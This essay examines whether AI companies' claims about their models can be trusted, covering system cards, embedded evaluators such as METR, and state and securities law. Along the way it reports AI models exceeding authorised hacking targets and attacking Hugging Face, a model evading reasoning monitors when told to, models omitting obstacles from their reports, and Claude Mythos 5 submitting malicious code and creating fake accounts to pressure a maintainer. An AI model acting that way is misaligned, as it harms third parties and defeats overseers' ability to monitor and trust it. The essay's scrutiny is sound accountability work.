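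OpenAI did not understate Astra's hacking ability. It tested the model without the safeguards that customers get, reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety rules. This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because OpenAI can also sell Astra's skill at finding flaws, and it plans to offer less restricted access to people who defend computer systems. Its incentive to advertise that skill may have outweighed its incentive to understate it, as apparently happened at the companies whose high hacking scores surprised the AI Digest's forecasters.

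A company can leave out a result more easily than it can understate one. Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, on whether attackers could hijack it, or on how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. When CAISI ran such tests, the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. It also resisted hijacking better than other downloadable models, so some of the missing results would have been favorable to Z.ai.

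Claims about a model's safeguards are harder to check than claims about its abilities, because a company can change the safeguards up to the day of release. After OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, it said that outside testers working for it had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had been unable to verify that version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

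Claims that a model is well behaved rest on evidence that is even more private. OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best keeps to what people want from it. After its models attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible hacking task will go beyond its authorised target. Without the usual safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The improvement may be real, but OpenAI wrote, ran and graded the test itself.

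Reuel and Hardy noticed that Astra's system card gives few details of another private test, for hallucination, and omits even the number of questions. The result is hard to interpret without that number. If there were 100 questions, a measured rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could easily explain a fall to 2%. If there were 10,000, the standard error would be 0.2 points, and the same fall would need another explanation.

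A post on the forum LessWrong, also called *GPT-6 Astra*, makes a more basic objection to both OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that companies cannot draw sweeping conclusions about a model's character from how often it misbehaves in everyday tasks.

### Bad news that companies published themselves

OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, and in the same post reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Companies use automated monitors to read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it did so more successfully than Sol, at least on simpler tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class "could evade" its monitors under adversarial conditions.

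In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its newest models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In October, Anthropic had published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, about a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July. During the test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty".

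These disclosures are weaker evidence of the companies' honesty than their wording suggests, because some of the facts would have come out anyway. The institute knew what Mythos 5 had done and published its own investigation that month, so Anthropic had little to gain by playing the incident down and much to lose if its account looked evasive by comparison. Customers would eventually have discovered that OpenAI's models were leaving out obstacles, and OpenAI announced the fault together with new instructions for its programming tool that substantially reduce it.

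The finding about monitoring is the best evidence that OpenAI was more candid than outside checks would have forced it to be. OpenAI runs those monitors itself, so few outsiders could have discovered the weakness, and the finding weakens the headline claim on the same page. OpenAI did soften it by stressing that the evidence comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning behind complex tasks. Both points are relevant to how worried readers should be.

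Legal duty might explain some of this openness. California's law against misleading statements covers catastrophic risk, which could include a model that evades its monitors. It is much less likely to cover a model that fails to mention a missing file. Companies may also want a reputation for candour among researchers, officials and customers, so a less honest company has a reason to admit small faults. Suppose honest companies publish some bad news at 90% of their launches, and companies hiding something worse do so at 60%. By Bayes' rule, a reader who began at even odds should be only 60% confident that a company is honest after reading one such admission.

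Companies' reported scores tend to hold up on GPQA, where anyone can buy access to the model and rerun the 198 questions. The doubtful scores come from secret tests, private versions of a model, and harnesses that nobody else used. This pattern suggests that companies report accurately more because they expect to be checked than because of the law, but it doesn't prove it. GPQA is also simpler to run, so honest testers would agree on it more often anyway.

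A detailed admission is more useful than a general one because critics can analyze the details. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, uses OpenAI's published data to argue against the company's conclusion. Among the runs in which each model behaved correctly, Astra showed signs of doing so for the testers' benefit less often than Sol in the hacking test, but more often in every other test for which OpenAI reported the figures. The post is arguing a case, but readers can check its numbers in the system card.

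Corrections are also easier to trace in the system card than in the launch post. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to Astra's system card. In the entry for 22 September, the company explains that it revised the model's medical test scores because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. To find the changes to the launch post, Forlini had to go through archived copies one by one.

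## What do outside assessors, laws and investors add?

Anyone can rerun a public test, but outsiders can't rerun a private test on a model that only its developer has. In September 2026, after the public learned how OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside assessors roughly the same access as employees. These assessors can make it more likely that someone discovers a distorted claim, and fines and lawsuits can increase what the company loses when that happens.

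### The terms of access

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had begun work by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members use Anthropic's offices and equipment and see about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can make METR remove information in agreed categories of sensitive material, and it decides what falls into those categories.

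Anthropic compares the team to resident bank examiners, the officials who work inside the banks they supervise. A bank can't remove its examiners, but Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three others. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's private tests for faults such as deception. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning,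 in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI picked the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it.

OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential material or delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to cut even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

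These terms are narrower than the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

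### What METR found at Anthropic

OpenAI's assessors have only just started, so the evidence comes from Anthropic. It concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which outsiders can't measure. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly twice the fastest pace of progress it sustained before AI contributed much. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

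METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was that progress had sped up by a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

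The public sentence matched what Anthropic thought most likely, so it wasn't false, but it left out the company's doubt. That doubt mattered to anyone who wanted to know whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold, and an outsider could not have spotted the omission. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

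In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research. Part of the evidence was a small survey of staff, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since. It published an updated review that covered the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and kept the original review public so readers could see what the company had first written.

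In November METR published its own estimate, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

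Readers can't check how METR reached its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

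METR's access therefore let it scrutinize Anthropic's claims, but the public could do so only in part. The public learns that an informed outsider disagrees with Anthropic's wording, which is much more than it knew before, but it has to take the reasons on trust.

### How the terms compare with those of rating agencies

Credit ratings were least reliable where the seller of a bond chose the rating agency, paid it, and controlled what information it saw. The terms under which outside AI assessors work differ mainly in payment and in what the assessors can tell readers.

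| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Agencies rating mortgage securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Fee from the issuer |
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | The issuer |
| Access | Anthropic can decline requests | OpenAI decides on each extra request | The issuer could withhold details of the loans |
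| Control over publication | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask for cuts, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | The issuer could turn down a grade before investors saw it |
| What readers learn about the limits | METR can disclose redactions that affected its findings | Transluce will list the requests OpenAI declined | Nothing about rejected grades |

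The absence of a fee matters. METR and Transluce earn nothing from these assessments, so a harsh verdict costs them no revenue.

Assessors who criticise a company could lose access to it, and they need access as much as a rating agency needs clients. METR notes in its November report that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its reliance on good relations with the companies shaped the process, and that it left out some unflattering claims. METR also says on its website that AI companies give it access and tokens (units of model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

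Personal ties are another source of pressure. A member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague review that person's work. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Goodfire has more at stake. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

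Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can avoid holding equity more easily than it can avoid operational dependence, because it can't do this work without the company's cooperation.

Outside assessors' right to disclose the limits of their work is the clearest improvement on the mortgage ratings. Investors never heard when an issuer stopped a rating. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR told its readers about the change, though they still don't know how the computing power is divided.

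This advantage could shrink as assessments become compulsory. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord of September 2026. The commitments are voluntary. If companies choose and pay their auditors, and officials accept any auditor's approval, lenient auditors will have valuable approval to sell, as rating agencies did once regulators relied on their grades. Public funding could avoid that. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments might support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

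### Laws against false statements and missing ones

California's SB 53 covers both misleading disclosures and missing ones. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and disclose a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model. The law also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt from this ban, but the exemption doesn't excuse a failure to file a required report.

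SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence. They must describe and justify the removal as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so state lawyers could later compare what a company published with what it knew. A case might still be hard to make. In the August risk report, Anthropic's public wording agreed with its private central estimate, so it could argue that the wording was reasonable and honest, even though the private version was more informative.

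New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, her office announced that the state's attorney general could sue over missing reports or false statements.

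In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike a fine alone, an audit makes dishonesty more likely to be exposed. It also doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, as METR's access does.

The fines are small compared with the companies' revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's is $1 million per violation. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were earning $1 million about every 17 minutes. Even for the smallest company that New York's law covers, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that would gain $20 million by overstating its model's safety would still profit after a $1 million fine, even if it were certain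 to be caught. Its total fines would not reach $20 million until its twentieth violation in California or its eighth in New York.

These laws are probably better at getting companies to publish documents than at stopping them from lying. Publishing a document costs a company little, and anyone can see when it is missing. A company can gain far more from a false statement than it would pay in fines, and to prove the lie, a state needs evidence of what the company knew. What comes out in court may hurt the company more than the fine, because customers and investors would read it too.

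### What investors can sue over

Investors can claim much larger sums. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. To hold an IPO, a company must file a registration statement that describes its business and its risks.

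Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact, or was misleading because it left one out. They don't have to prove that the company lied. Its directors and bankers can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company itself cannot, so it can owe as much for an honest factual error as for a lie.

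Buyers can recover at most the difference between the offer price and the shares' value when they sue, or the price they got if they have already sold. If a misstatement drove Anthropic's shares down to $73, which is $10 below the offer price, the loss on 980 million shares would be $9.8 billion, almost ten thousand times New York's maximum fine for a first violation. But Fortune reported that by 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, so they would have to fall by almost a third before a Section 11 claim was worth anything.

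For statements after the offering, investors mostly rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which covers fraud in buying and selling shares. It can apply to launch posts and executives' remarks as well as official filings, and it covers private companies that sell shares. Investors must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Courts also dismiss claims over vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. A lawsuit could be based on a precise false benchmark score, but probably not on the phrase "our most aligned model".

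Since 1995, US law has protected companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong if the forecasts came with meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts may still reject a claim about a forecast in an offering document if specific warnings accompanied it.

In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company's offering document, the Supreme Court held that an opinion the company sincerely held is not an untrue fact merely because it proved wrong. The company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission made the statement misleading. If an AI company wrote in an offering document, "We believe our safeguards would stop an attacker," investors couldn't win just because an attacker got through,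 but they might win if the company's own testers had already got through and the document didn't mention it.

This rule comes closer than the Brier score to punishing dishonesty itself, because it depends on what the company believed and knew. But a company can still easily avoid it by being vague. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic wrote in its registration statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The phrase gives no date and, like the "serious possibility" that puzzled Sherman Kent's readers, no probability.

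Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That could matter in court. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning that security problems might happen when it allegedly knew that one already had. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 leaves room for honest disagreement about Anthropic's threshold, and investors may not have lost anything, since a company whose research is accelerating might be worth more.

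Securities law protects people who lose money on shares, so it gives a company reason not to overstate what its models can do or hide a danger that would lower its share price. It does much less about understated capabilities or harm to people who don't own its shares.

American regulators have so far acted mostly against smaller companies and more obvious falsehoods. In March 2024 the SEC announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

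The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, brought a case in 2025 that more closely resembles a dispute over a benchmark. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing found the tool was 53% accurate on general text, barely better than a coin toss. Workado agreed to stop making claims it could not support and to notify customers, but paid no fine.

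In these cases the regulator could check an advertised fact against company records or a repeat test. It would be much harder for a regulator to decide whether 99.9% or 62.7% is the fairer score for GPT-6 Astra, since both are accurate and OpenAI disclosed how it got the higher one.

### The reward for optimism

A public share price also gives a company more to gain from exaggeration. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a claim that raised the share price by 1% would have added about $17.5 billion to the company's value. Employees and executives who own shares can sell them before anyone disproves the claim. If investors later sue, the company usually pays, so most of the cost falls on whoever owns the shares by then.

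Banks that sell a company's shares often publish forecasts about it too. Hong and Kubik found that such firms tended to reward optimistic analysts, so several people who gain from optimism about AI companies may pass it along.

Selling shares may also change which distortions benefit a company. Before its offering, Anthropic had reason to play down how fast AI was speeding up its research, since a high figure might alarm regulators. Shareholders may find the same figure attractive. Anthropic's public wording moved from "not yet" in August to "may imminently" in November, but its research may have sped up in between, and METR was about to publish its own estimate. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of investors, assessors and faster progress on the wording.

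Share prices also move for many other reasons. Anthropic's share price fell below $83 within a week of the sale and was far above that by early December. An investor who sues for fraud has to show how much of a drop came from the exposure of a false claim, and when prices are this volatile, the company can plausibly blame much of the drop on something else.
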